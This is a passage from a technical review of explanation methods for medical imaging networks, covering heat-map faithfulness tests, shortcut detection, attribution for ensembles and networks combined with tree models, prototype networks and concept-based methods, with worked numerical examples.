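For each search, Zhang and colleagues report the correlation between how much the prediction changed and how much the map changed. A trustworthy method would have a correlation close to 1. The highest correlation was 0.25 in the first search and 0.12 in the second.

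These experiments prove that a heat map and a score can change independently, but not that they often do. X-rays do not acquire such patterns by accident. For Grad-CAM, the first result also follows partly from the method itself, because its rescaling hides how strong the evidence is.

The team also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype, without access to its design or weights. They altered X-rays to mislead three networks of their own, then ran the same images through the prototype, which computed its own heat maps. Its performance fell by 8.6% on average over four findings, while its heat maps stayed similar to the originals, with a similarity above 0.88. A fall of that size leaves most predictions roughly unchanged, so the similarity of the maps is less surprising here than in the main experiment. Even so, an outsider could degrade the prototype's answers without seeing its code,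 and the heat maps would have shown little sign of the change.

A radiologist would not have noticed the alterations either. Two readers looked at 270 pairs of X-rays, each an original and its altered copy, and tried to pick out the altered one. The reader with 15 years' experience was right 121 times and the one with two years' experience 63 times. Guessing would have given about 135 correct answers, so neither reader beat chance, and the result does not support Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that experience helps. A score of 63 is too low to be bad luck, so the less experienced reader may have seen some difference and regularly mistaken the original for the altered copy.

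### Deletion and insertion scores

Researchers can also alter the regions a heat map highlights and check whether the network's output changes. Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced RISE, popularised two scores based on this test in 2018. For the deletion score, software covers the image patch by patch, starting with the patch the map ranks highest, and records the network's output after each step. The output should fall quickly if the map is faithful, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For the insertion score, the software starts with an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, and a larger area is better.

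The pneumonia network that relied on a metal marker gave the uncovered image a score of 0.80. The score fell to 0.78 with the hazy patch of lung covered and to 0.35 with the marker covered. Suppose the image has four patches, and the other two hardly affect the score.

| Patches covered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map that ranks the marker first | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
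| Map that ranks the haze first | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The deletion score correctly favours the map that a radiologist would find absurd. An overlap score would have favoured the other one.

The weakness of deletion scores, as with occlusion maps, is that the blank squares themselves may lower the output, wherever they are. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much this matters in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and computed deletion scores using four ways of removing a patch. As a control, they also removed patches in random order.

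| How the software removed a patch | Random order | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled it with an extremely dark value | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.347 |
| Filled it with an extremely bright value | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.332 |
| Filled it with the scan's own darkest value | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.323 |
| Made the network ignore it | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 |

With extremely dark patches, HiResCAM scored no better than random order, and Grad-CAM scored only slightly better. A developer who ran only that version of the test would conclude that both maps were worthless, but in the last row the same maps do far better than chance. The random-order column changes most, which fits the idea that a dark patch ruins the prediction wherever it falls.

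Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, a method designed for transformers, were the best two methods throughout. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends on how patches are removed, and these two did trade places, but the differences between them were within the margin of error. What fills the removed patches matters more for whether a method beats chance.

The fourth way of removing a patch, setting its influence on the other patches to zero, is the cleanest. It works in a transformer but not in a CNN, because a convolutional filter needs some value at every position. Sara Hooker and colleagues worked around this in 2019 by removing the highlighted pixels from the whole training set and training the network again. Several popular methods did little better than random rankings. But retraining produces a different network, which may find other evidence for the same label.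 Its accuracy then stays high and the map scores badly, even if the original network depended on exactly the pixels that the map highlighted.

### Brain scans with known answers

Overlap and deletion scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows what the network used. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem by choosing what the networks had to predict so that they would know what the networks used. They used unaltered brain MRI scans from about 45,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

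A network trained to estimate the volume of the hippocampus could do so from the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the middle of the brain, because brain structures shrink together with age and vary together with head size. If a heat map then highlighted the ventricles, it could be wrong, or it could correctly show what the network used. The team therefore took many measurements from elsewhere in the brain, extracted the main patterns they shared, and subtracted from each person's hippocampal volume the part that those patterns could predict. What remained varied almost entirely with the hippocampus itself.

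They did the same for other structures and trained a three-dimensional CNN to predict each corrected value. As a check, they erased the target structure from the scans, and the predictions became useless. Three further kinds of task were less artificial:

- An "artificial disease" that a person had if one corrected measurement was high and another, from a different part of the brain, was low. A good map should highlight both places.
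- The total amount of white matter lesions, which are common in older people and which existing software had already outlined in each scan.
- The person's age. Here nobody knows the right answer, so the team could only compare the maps with published findings on how brains age.

Grad-CAM and LRP are two of the methods that neuroimaging researchers use most. Grad-CAM failed to locate the target reliably, even in the simplest tasks. Its maps were diffuse and often centred on the wrong place. LRP, with its usual rules, gave sharper maps but highlighted large areas outside the target. It seemed to respond to strong contrasts, such as the border between the ventricles and the surrounding tissue.

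Siegel and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad, which was consistently accurate and needs no baseline. DeepLIFT and multiplying the gradient by the image also did well, but both need a baseline, and zero brightness in a brain scan means "outside the brain" rather than "no evidence". SmoothGrad's maps need some smoothing and thresholding afterwards, and they were less precise for the scattered lesions of a single patient.

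The ranking reversed on everyday photographs, where LRP and Grad-CAM did better than SmoothGrad. Siegel and colleagues infer that developers had tuned LRP and Grad-CAM, perhaps unintentionally, for pictures of distinct objects with sharp edges. If so, good results on photographs are not a reason to trust a method on scans.

The choice of method can reverse a medical conclusion. When the team explained a network that estimated age from scans of people with multiple sclerosis, LRP suggested that the network relied on the ventricles more in these patients than in healthy people, while SmoothGrad suggested that it relied on them less.

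Highlighting outside the target is not necessarily an error. Suppose a person's hippocampus has a volume of 4.0 ml and the rest of the brain predicts 3.6 ml, so the corrected value is +0.4 ml. To get this number, a network may have to measure the hippocampus and also use the rest of the brain to work out what to subtract. Erasing the hippocampus would still make the predictions useless, because the 0.4 ml difference can't be worked out from the 3.6 ml alone. Some of the colour that counted against LRP could therefore be faithful. Siegel and colleagues call such regions suppressor variables and discuss them as a danger in real applications. This argument is a weaker defence of Grad-CAM, which often failed to highlight the target at all.

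SmoothGrad's success here is hard to reconcile with its results on Arun's X-rays, where it was among the worst methods. The brain study is better evidence about faithfulness, because Arun and colleagues did not know what their networks had used and compared maps without first removing the noise. But it covers only CNNs on structural brain MRI, so a hospital could not assume that SmoothGrad is reliable on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM's record is equally mixed, since it had the best insertion score on Poolpol's breast scans. A large, soft blob can contain the evidence, so that covering it lowers the network's score, without showing which small structure inside it mattered.

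### Finding shortcuts

Perhaps the best reason to compute a heat map is to expose a shortcut. In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks trained to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays had learned to use cues such as text on the image and the markers for the patient's left and right sides. If most of the positive X-rays in a collection come from one hospital and most of the negative ones from another, any mark used by only one of the hospitals predicts the label.

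Testing the network at another hospital does not always reveal the problem, because the new hospital's images may have similar marks. DeGrave and colleagues argued that developers should also examine the network's reasoning. *“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* takes up this point and reports that, in gradient maps, its network responded to ground-glass opacities and nodules in the lungs. It is reassuring that these are plausible signs of disease, but finding what one hoped to see in a few maps does not rule out a shortcut.

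In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested this kind of inspection by planting artefacts in training images so that the networks were certain to rely on them. They then examined whether explanations would reveal this reliance to a person who did not know what to look for. The explanations were largely ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to an artefact in networks that did not use it. A faint glow over both lungs has many possible meanings and is harder to interpret than a bright spot on a metal marker, which requires no expertise.

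*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) replaces inspection by eye with a statistical test called OSCAR. The test suits shortcuts that people cannot see, such as the traces of a patient's sex that a network can find in an X-ray. To audit a network that detects pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the developer needs two more networks, one trained to predict the patient's sex and another trained to detect effusion from data in which the condition is equally common in men and women, so that sex does not help predict it.

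The software computes heat maps from all three networks for every test image, divides the images into small blocks, and ranks the blocks by their average attribution. The median rank of each block over all the images gives one ranking per network. If the audited network uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the sex network more than the task requires. Some resemblance is innocent, because any chest X-ray network will probably attend to the lungs. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes what both rankings share with the balanced network:

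ρ = (r_AS − r_AB × r_SB) / √[(1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_SB²)]

Here r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings, and A, S and B stand for the audited, sex and balanced networks. If r_AS is 0.8, r_AB is 0.6 and r_SB is 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.5 / 0.69 = 0.72.

Achara and colleagues built biased networks to test this. In the training data, 4,975 of the 5,000 X-rays with an effusion came from women, and 4,975 of the 5,000 without one came from men. On a balanced test set, the ResNet50 version was right only 26% of the time in the group where it did worst. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for ResNet50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for InceptionV3, depending on how the software divided the images. It was 0.89 for a similarly biased network that detects Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. As the team made the training data for the X-ray networks more balanced, the correlation fell towards zero.

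The fall in correlation with milder bias is better evidence that OSCAR would be useful on real data than the high correlations are. In the biased data, 99.5% of the labels would be the same if they recorded sex instead of effusion, so the audited network and the sex network had learned nearly the same task. Few hospital datasets are that strongly biased.

OSCAR did improve on an older check, which tests whether a simple model can recover the patient's sex from the network's internal values. The simple model scored 0.924 for the biased ResNet50 and 0.909 for the balanced one. Both networks contained the information, but only the biased one relied heavily on it.

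Achara and colleagues calculated p-values by randomly shuffling the blocks, which probably overstates the certainty of their results. A Grad-CAM map from ResNet50 starts as 49 cells, which the software enlarges and then cuts into 196 or 784 blocks. Neighbouring blocks are therefore nearly identical, but the shuffling treats them as independent.

Locating the shortcut did not make it easy to remove. The team used the results to dampen the shortcut regions inside the network and amplify the others. ResNet50, trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, had learned to rely on signs of the person's gender, and the adjustment raised its accuracy for the worst-performing group from 21% to 75%. On the X-rays, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose only from 26% to 30% with ResNet50 and fell from 35% to 33% with InceptionV3. There was no single region to dampen, because the traces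 of sex seem to be spread across the whole chest, perhaps partly through the shadow of breast tissue, and effusions vary in position.

OSCAR also needs images that line up with one another and heat maps that are at least roughly faithful. By default it uses Grad-CAM, which performed very badly on brain scans. Most importantly, OSCAR can find a shortcut without anyone knowing what it looks like, but the developer has to suspect which attribute it is linked to, such as sex, the scanner or the hospital, and have that attribute on record for every patient.

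## Explaining several networks together, and networks joined to trees

A heat map explains one network, but many image-reading systems average the outputs of several. Others pass a network's output to a tree ensemble along with the patient's laboratory values. Developers usually explain each part separately and then combine the explanations. Whether the combined explanation accounts for the final score depends on the method.

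### Which explanations can be averaged

Suppose M networks score the same X-ray and the system reports their mean. The gradient of that mean at pixel i is

∂/∂xᵢ [ (f₁ + … + f_M) / M ] = (1/M) Σ ∂fₘ / ∂xᵢ

so the average of the gradient maps is exactly the gradient map of the ensemble. This property is called linearity. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, list it among the axioms behind both Shapley values and integrated gradients. Occlusion has it too. If covering a patch of lung lowers one network's score by 0.30 and another's by 0.10, it lowers their mean by 0.20.

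Linearity only helps if every map uses the same baseline or the same rule for missing inputs. The software also has to average the individual maps before modifying them. Taking absolute values first, as some SmoothGrad software does, would highlight pixels whose effects cancel in the mean score.

The maps must also explain the quantity that the system averages. Many ensembles average probabilities, while the software explains log-odds. The gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of its log-odds. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.50 but only about 0.02 at p = 0.98. If one network outputs 0.50 and another 0.98, and their log-odds are equally sensitive to a pixel, the first contributes about 13 times as much to the change in the mean probability. Averaging the two log-odds maps would weight them equally.

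Merrill and colleagues describe a similar problem in lending, where companies often convert a combined score into a rank. eCARTv5 makes this kind of conversion when it scales its score by specificity. Averaged attributions explain the mean before the conversion, not the displayed score.

### Averaged Grad-CAM maps

Grad-CAM is not linear, because it replaces negative values with zero and then rescales the map. Two networks with opposite evidence show the effect.

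| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted map | [1, 0; 0, −1] | [−1, 0; 0, 1] | [0, 0; 0, 0] |
| After removing negative values | [1, 0; 0, 0] | [0, 0; 0, 1] | [0.5, 0; 0, 0.5] |

The evidence in each corner cancels out, so neither corner changes the ensemble's score. The average of the finished maps still highlights both corners at 0.5, so a radiologist would see two suspicious regions.

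The remedy is to average the weighted maps before removing negative values. Grad-CAM would compute the same result if the software treated the ensemble as one large network, because the gradient of the mean with respect to any feature map is 1/M times the gradient in that map's own network. Rescaling should also come last, because rescaling each map separately would make a network with very faint evidence count as much as one with strong evidence.

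Even a correct average can hide a fault in one network. *Automatic ovarian tumors recognition system based on ensemble convolutional neural network* averaged the finished Grad-CAM maps of three networks that classify ovarian tumours on ultrasound. In its example, the map of one network, Xception, partly highlighted the background and the text on the image. The averaged map highlighted these less and came closest to the view of three experts, which the team counted as an improvement. But if Xception still supplies a third of the score, a developer needs to know that it may be responding to text.

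### Maps of disagreement

Besides the mean, software can show how much the networks' attributions vary at each pixel, usually as a standard deviation. Suppose five networks all give one region an attribution of 0.4, while another region gets 1 from two networks and 0 from the other three. Both regions have a mean of 0.4, but their standard deviations are 0 and 0.49. A radiologist could learn from this that the second region influenced only two of the networks, which is a reason to examine it independently.

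A region may still matter when the networks disagree about it, because those that highlight it may be right. In *MENet*, a 2024 ensemble for lung CT, one network's map of a scan with a malignant tumour highlighted the right part of the lung, another's the nodules and a third's the corners of the lung. The study took this as evidence that the networks capture complementary information. It could equally mean that one network found the tumour and the other two relied on something irrelevant. Covering each region and rerunning the networks would help to distinguish these explanations.

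Some of the disagreement between networks' gradient maps is only noise. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* that maps from separately trained networks had little in common. They averaged the gradient within patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which made the maps much more alike without the need to train an ensemble. The tests used everyday photographs. As with XRAI, part of the gain may come from the patch borders, which depend on the picture and not on the network.

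Low disagreement is even easier to misread, because all five networks may have learned to rely on the same irrelevant feature, such as a hospital's metal marker. The marker would then be bright on the average map but blank on the map of disagreement.

### Two chest X-ray ensembles

Liz, Tagarro and colleagues (2021), in *Ensembles of Convolutional Neural Network Models for Pediatric Pneumonia Diagnosis*, trained five small CNNs to detect consolidation, an area where fluid or pus has replaced the air in the lung. They had 950 X-rays of children and gave each network a different split of the training data. Averaging the five probabilities raised the score for separating X-rays with consolidation from those without it from 0.80 to 0.89, and the share of consolidations detected from 65% to 72%. On a public collection of 5,856 X-rays, which gave the networks more to learn from, averaging raised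 the score for telling pneumonia from normal lungs only from 0.966 to 0.976.

The team measured these gains but supported the averaged heat maps with only three example X-rays. In one, the average map covered nearly all of the affected area, while a single network's map covered a small part. An average includes every area that any of the five networks highlighted, so it will usually be larger whether or not it is more faithful. Liz and colleagues also advise staff to look closely at areas where both the average and the standard deviation are high, but they did not test whether this helps. In Saporta and colleagues' comparison a year later, maps averaged over 30 CNNs still fell well short of radiologists' outlines.

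The maps also explain a different quantity from the one the ensemble averages. Each network has one output for consolidation and one for its absence, and the probability depends on the difference between them. The software explained each output separately, before any conversion to probabilities. A region that raises both outputs equally would be bright on both maps but leave the probability unchanged. This may be why one network gave a child with consolidation only a 26% probability of having it, although its consolidation map highlighted the right place. Liz and colleagues concluded that the map showed evidence of consolidation despite the wrong classification, but the same region may also have raised the opposing output.

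In a newer ensemble, *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, Laksara and Thayasivam (2025) averaged nine networks that look for 14 findings. The ensemble's average score was 0.856, against 0.851 for the best single network. They also averaged the finished Grad-CAM maps and wrote that the result is more reliable than a single map but, as with the earlier ensemble, they did not measure its reliability. They left for future work whether the maps differ more when the networks' predictions differ more.

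The software shows a map only when the ensemble's probability exceeds 0.5. The study's thresholds for the 14 findings lie between 0.19 and 0.37, so an X-ray could count as positive for pneumonia with a probability of 0.30 and have no map to explain the result.

Laksara and Thayasivam did measure disagreement between the predictions:

D = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ),  H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

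H is the entropy, which is highest at a probability of 0.5, and p̄ is the mean probability. If two networks give 0.1 and 0.9, D is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. D is zero if both give 0.5, and also if both give 0.9 and are wrong.

| Finding | Score for separating patients with and without it | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hernia | 0.994 | 0.0133 |
| Infiltration | 0.708 | 0.0193 |
| Mass | 0.913 | 0.0283 |

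The networks did worst on infiltration, but they disagreed less about it than about any other finding except hernia. They disagreed most about masses, which they detected well. Seven of the nine networks are versions of DenseNet-121, and all nine learned from the same labels, which software extracted from radiology reports with about 90% accuracy. Networks that learn the same errors will agree on them. Laksara and Thayasivam interpret the low disagreement as a sign that the ensemble is close to the best possible for these data. They may be right that better labels would help more than another network, but agreement among such similar networks is poor evidence for that claim.

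### Image networks joined to patient records

Linearity also applies to combinations of different kinds of model, provided the system adds their scores. In *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, Shamout, Shen and colleagues (2021) took a weighted average of the predictions from a CNN that uses the chest X-ray and a boosted model that uses vital signs and laboratory values. For deterioration within 96 hours, the CNN scored 0.738, the boosted model 0.770 and the combination 0.786. The heat maps cover only the CNN, so they do not show how much the X-ray contributed to the combined risk.

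A fuller explanation would be easy to compute. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for the CNN and 0.6 for the earlier lactate tree. The CNN gives the patient a risk of 0.50 against an average of 0.20, and the tree gives 0.60 against an average of 0.15. The combined risk is then 0.56 against an average of 0.17, a difference of 0.39. The X-ray accounts for 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 of this difference, lactate for 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.14 and blood pressure for 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.13, which together make up the whole difference. Multiplying the CNN's own attributions by 0.4 would spread the X-ray's 0.12 over the image.

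This stops working when a tree takes the CNN's internal features as inputs. *HED-Net*, a system from January 2026 for breast ultrasound, extracts 4,352 features from three CNNs and passes them to XGBoost. SHAP then ranks the features. A developer can learn that image feature 37 raised the risk, but not what the feature responds to, because TreeSHAP divides credit among the trees' inputs and doesn't trace how the CNN computed them. The same problem occurs with logistic regression. In *Revolutionizing thyroid nodule diagnosis in Hashimoto’s thyroiditis*, the most important variable is "DL-3", and a clinician can learn only that lower values raise the model's output.

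HED-Net also produces a Grad-CAM map for each CNN, but these maps explain the CNNs' classifications, which XGBoost does not use. XGBoost could classify a lesion as malignant when all three CNNs classify it as benign, and the maps would then explain the benign classifications instead of XGBoost's. A plain average of the three CNNs' probabilities is easier to explain, and it was more accurate than XGBoost on all three test sets (88.5% against 87.2%, 90.5% against 86.1%, and 97.0% against 84.8%). The size of this advantage is uncertain because the test sets had only 33 to 156 images.

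Many studies explain the two halves of a mixed model separately. *Multimodal model integrating ultrasound and demographic data*, on knee osteoarthritis, removed the branch for patient characteristics from the trained model and applied SHAP to that branch alone. *Multimodal data fusion of dual-modal DWI-ADC MRI and clinical variables*, on stroke, did much the same but states that its SHAP values cover the clinical branch "rather than the complete fusion framework". Separate explanations cannot show interactions between the halves, such as a shadow on the X-ray that raises the risk only in patients with high lactate.

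### Carrying the credit back to the pixels

To get from feature 37 to a place on the X-ray, the software has to explain the trees and the CNN as one chain. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, do this with a rule that their 2022 journal version calls G-DeepSHAP. TreeSHAP first gives each image feature j a credit cⱼ, comparing the patient with one reference patient. DeepLIFT then divides the difference in that feature between the two patients, zⱼ − z′ⱼ, among the parts of the image. The credit for region r is

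credit(r) = Σⱼ cⱼ × dᵣⱼ / (zⱼ − z′ⱼ)

where dᵣⱼ is the part of the difference that DeepLIFT attributes to region r. These parts add up to zⱼ − z′ⱼ, so the regions' credits add up to cⱼ and nothing is lost between the stages. The software repeats the calculation for many reference patients and averages the results.

Suppose the second split of the lactate tree tests feature 37, with a cut-off of 1.2, instead of blood pressure. The feature is 2.5 for the patient and 0.5 for the reference patient. TreeSHAP gives lactate 0.35 and the feature 0.20, the same values as in the blood pressure version. If DeepLIFT attributes 1.5 of the 2.0 rise in the feature to haze in the lung and 0.5 to a metal marker, the haze gets 0.20 × 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.15 and the marker gets 0.05.

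The total is correct, but its split between the haze and the marker is only approximate. Without the marker, the feature would still be 2.0, above the cut-off, and the marker alone would raise it only to 1.0. The marker therefore never affects the prediction, and exact Shapley values would give the haze all 0.20. The error arises because, as *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) explains, the rule passes credit back in proportion, as if the later stage were linear. A tree's output changes in steps. If the feature differed by only 0.02 between the two patients but that difference crossed the cut-off, the rule would multiply DeepLIFT's values by 0.20 / 0.02 = 10. Contributions of +1.00 and −0.98 would become +10.0 and −9.8, although the model's output is a probability and must lie between 0 and 1.

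Merrill and colleagues' method also handles such chains, by extending integrated gradients to functions that jump, as trees do at their cut-offs.

Chen and colleagues tested their rule on a CNN whose features feed boosted trees, but the task was to recognise handwritten zeros. The rule was about ten times faster than methods that need only the model's outputs. Removing the 10% of pixels it ranked highest changed the predictions more than removing those chosen by LIME or KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP. The speed is encouraging, but a digit on a blank background is a much easier case than a faint opacity behind a rib. Chen and colleagues consider the rule better suited to finding faults in models than to high-stakes decisions, for which they suggest exact methods or readable models.

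The rule also requires the models' owners to cooperate. Mu, Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration*, fed the output of a DenseNet-121 and an existing ward score into a small neural network. One of the two scores they tried, the Epic Deterioration Index, is proprietary. A hospital could calculate how much that index added to a patient's risk, but not which vital signs accounted for the increase. Under Chen and colleagues' scheme, the hospital would send the index's credit to the manufacturer, which would divide it among the original variables without revealing its model. Both sides would have to use the same reference patients, each with an X-ray and a full set of readings.

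The choice of those patients also matters. Chen and colleagues explained a 74-year-old man's predicted risk of death by comparing him first with the general population and then with other older men. Age and sex dominated the first explanation. In the second, sex no longer contributed, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more.

### Hiding parts of the raw data

Software can avoid the internal features by hiding parts of the original data and rerunning the whole system. *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026) did this for cancer records, treating each time step of the measurements and each word fragment of the clinical notes as a separate input to SHAP. The same approach would work on a CNN joined to trees without access to the internals of either, but it is slow and, like SHAP for images, can only sample the possible combinations of inputs.

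Comparing the contribution of the X-ray as a whole with that of the record requires only two inputs, and so four combinations for each reference patient. In the example with feature 37, the exact Shapley values are again 0.35 for the record, where only lactate contributes, and 0.20 for the X-ray. A clinician could use such a comparison to notice that a score depends heavily on an X-ray taken two days earlier.

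*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) used Shapley values of this kind to check heat maps. It calculated how much each type of scan contributed to a model's performance and compared this with the total positive attribution on that scan's heat map. A mismatch would suggest that the map misrepresents which scans the model relies on. The comparison does not test whether the map highlights the right areas within a scan.

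Masking parts of the internal features instead of the raw data takes less computation. *APOEFormer*, a 2026 model for Alzheimer's disease, replaces them with zeros, takes 200 samples for each patient, and averages the absolute SHAP values into one score per type of data. But a row of zeros may not correspond to any real scan or record. Averaging absolute values also adds up noise that would otherwise cancel, and removes the sign that shows whether the scan raised or lowered the patient's risk.

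Another option is to replace the unnamed features with something people can read. *Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications* (2022) described HAIM, a framework that turned images, notes and measurements into long lists of numbers for a predictive model. Petridis, Margaritis and colleagues, who had introduced HAIM, concede in *Holistic AI in Medicine; improved performance and explainability* (2025) that it "lacks explainability". Their new version uses generative AI to summarize the patient's relevant data, makes the prediction using that summary, and lets clinicians trace it back to the record. The average score rose from 0.799 to 0.903. A doctor can check the summary against the chart, which is impossible with an unnamed feature. But reading what went into a prediction does not show which sentence changed it. To find that out, the developers would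 still have to remove sentences and run the model again.

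## Prototypes, concepts and counterfactual images

A heat map can highlight the lower right lung without showing whether the network responded to haze, the edge of a rib or a tube. Developers have tried to describe the evidence the network used by matching it with past images, naming it in medical terms, or changing it and rerunning the network.

### Matching patches with learned examples

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a CNN that classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. The team tested it mainly on identifying 200 species of bird. One of the team, Cynthia Rudin, later argued that developers should stop explaining black boxes.

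The convolutional layers turn an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a list of 128 to 512 numbers. A prototype is another list of the same length, and each species has ten. For each prototype, the network finds the cell with the smallest squared distance d² and converts it into a similarity score:

s = log[ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ]

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the match is exact. The final layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results.

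Suppose a ProtoPNet for pneumonia has only two prototypes, a hazy patch from a patient with pneumonia and a clear patch from a healthy one. If ε is 0.0001 and a new X-ray has squared distances of 0.1 from the hazy patch and 1 from the clear patch, the similarities are 2.40 and 0.69. ProtoPNet's initial weights are 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for the others. The pneumonia score is then 2.40 − 0.35 = 2.05, and the healthy score is 0.69 − 1.20 = −0.51. These scores convert to a 93% probability of pneumonia.

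Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, penalising wrong answers, images with no patch close to a prototype of their own class, and images with a patch close to a prototype of another class. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so that it can be displayed as a real picture. The third retrains only the last layer's weights. Training needs only a label for each image, with no outlines.

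The model computes its prediction directly from the similarities and weights, so that part of the explanation is faithful by construction. The software marks the matching patch by enlarging the 7 by 7 map of similarities and boxing its highest values, usually those above the 90th percentile, according to *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023). This picture is less dependable because, as with Grad-CAM, the match may depend on something outside the box.

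### Patches that look alike only to the network

Two patches can have similar lists of numbers without looking alike to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed this on the same bird photographs. They started with a photograph in which ProtoPNet had matched the bird's head with a prototype of a head. After they changed pixels by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice, the network matched that prototype even more strongly with the bird's stomach. It still identified the species correctly.

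The team's second experiment is closer to hospital practice. They compressed the training photographs of half the species, as might happen when a collection combines several sources. When they replaced compressed test photographs of those species with the originals, which looked almost the same, the similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply. The network had learned to use traces of the compression, but its explanation showed only one bird's head matched with another. A doctor who saw two hazy patches side by side would likewise assume that the haze was what they had in common.

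Hoffmann and colleagues made ProtoPNet more robust by training it on altered images, but its accuracy fell. Other developers have used expert knowledge instead. IAIA-BL, a version of ProtoPNet for mammograms, penalises prototypes that respond to tissue outside a radiologist's outline. With PIP-Net, a person who notices a prototype for a coloured sticker beside a mole can set that prototype's weight to zero.

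### How much testing prototypes have had

*Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 486 studies of prototypes in medical imaging up to November 2026 and analysed 101 of them in detail. Its taxonomy describes a model by its representation, learning strategy and utilisation.

| Dimension | Question | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | What does a prototype encode? | One region of an image, as a fixed list of numbers, with several prototypes per class |
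| Learning strategy | How does training form and update it? | By gradients, from classification errors and distances |
| Utilisation | Does the finished model use it, and how? | Yes, through a fixed distance formula, with the matching image parts on display |

The last row matters most for explanation, because many models described as prototype-based do not explain their predictions. Some discard their prototypes after training, and none of the 27 image-outlining models in the detailed analysis shows a matching part or case. Of the 101 studies, 26 do show one. Only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful, for example by adding artefacts to images and switching prototypes off. Two tested them with people, one with a medical student and a non-expert, and the other with ten clinicians who read fetal ultrasound scans.

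The true number of tests with people may be somewhat higher, because for diagnosis and outlining Le and colleagues analysed only studies that introduced a new prototype design. They would have left out a study that tested an existing design with doctors.

### Testing a trained network for a concept

A radiologist might describe a breast mass as having a "spiculated margin", meaning that spikes radiate from its edge. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which checks whether a trained CNN responds to a concept like this.

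The developer collects mammograms with spiculated masses and a random set of other mammograms, runs both through the network and records the output of one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of recordings. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them, pointing towards the spiculated examples. For a mammogram x, the directional derivative measures how a small step in that direction would change the score for cancer:

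S(x) = lim [ h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x)) ] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v, as ε → 0

Here f(x) is the layer's output and h is the rest of the network. If the layer had only two values, with a gradient of (0.6, −0.2) and a concept vector of (0.8, 0.6), their dot product S would be 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which S is positive, so if S were positive for 80 of 100 cancer images, the score would be 0.80. Random vectors can also score highly by chance, so the developer has to compare the concept's score with theirs.

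The choice of layer needs care. In a network like DenseNet-121, only averaging and one set of weights follow the last feature maps, so the gradient there is the same for every image. Any vector at that layer, even a random one, therefore scores exactly 0 or 1 unless its effect is zero.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) also describes how vectors for one concept can be inconsistent between layers, depend on where in the image the concept appears, or mix several concepts. If most of the spiculated examples were large masses, for instance, the vector might partly represent size. The score also ignores how large the effect is, since a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one of 1. Using the derivative itself would not solve this, because it suffers from the same saturation as input gradients (*Best of both worlds*, 2021).

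TCAV is better suited to answering a developer's question about a whole class, such as whether the network responds to skin markings, than to explaining one patient's result.

### Predicting the findings before the diagnosis

In a concept bottleneck model, a CNN first scores named findings (the concepts), and a second model, often a simple weighted sum, uses only those scores to make the diagnosis. Suppose the CNN scores a mass 0.9 for a spiculated margin, 0.7 for an irregular shape and 0.1 for calcification. With weights of 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5 and a constant of −2, the total is 0.65, which converts to a 66% risk of cancer. A radiologist can correct a wrong score, which a heat map does not allow. If the margin is in fact smooth, changing 0.9 to 0 lowers the risk to 24%.

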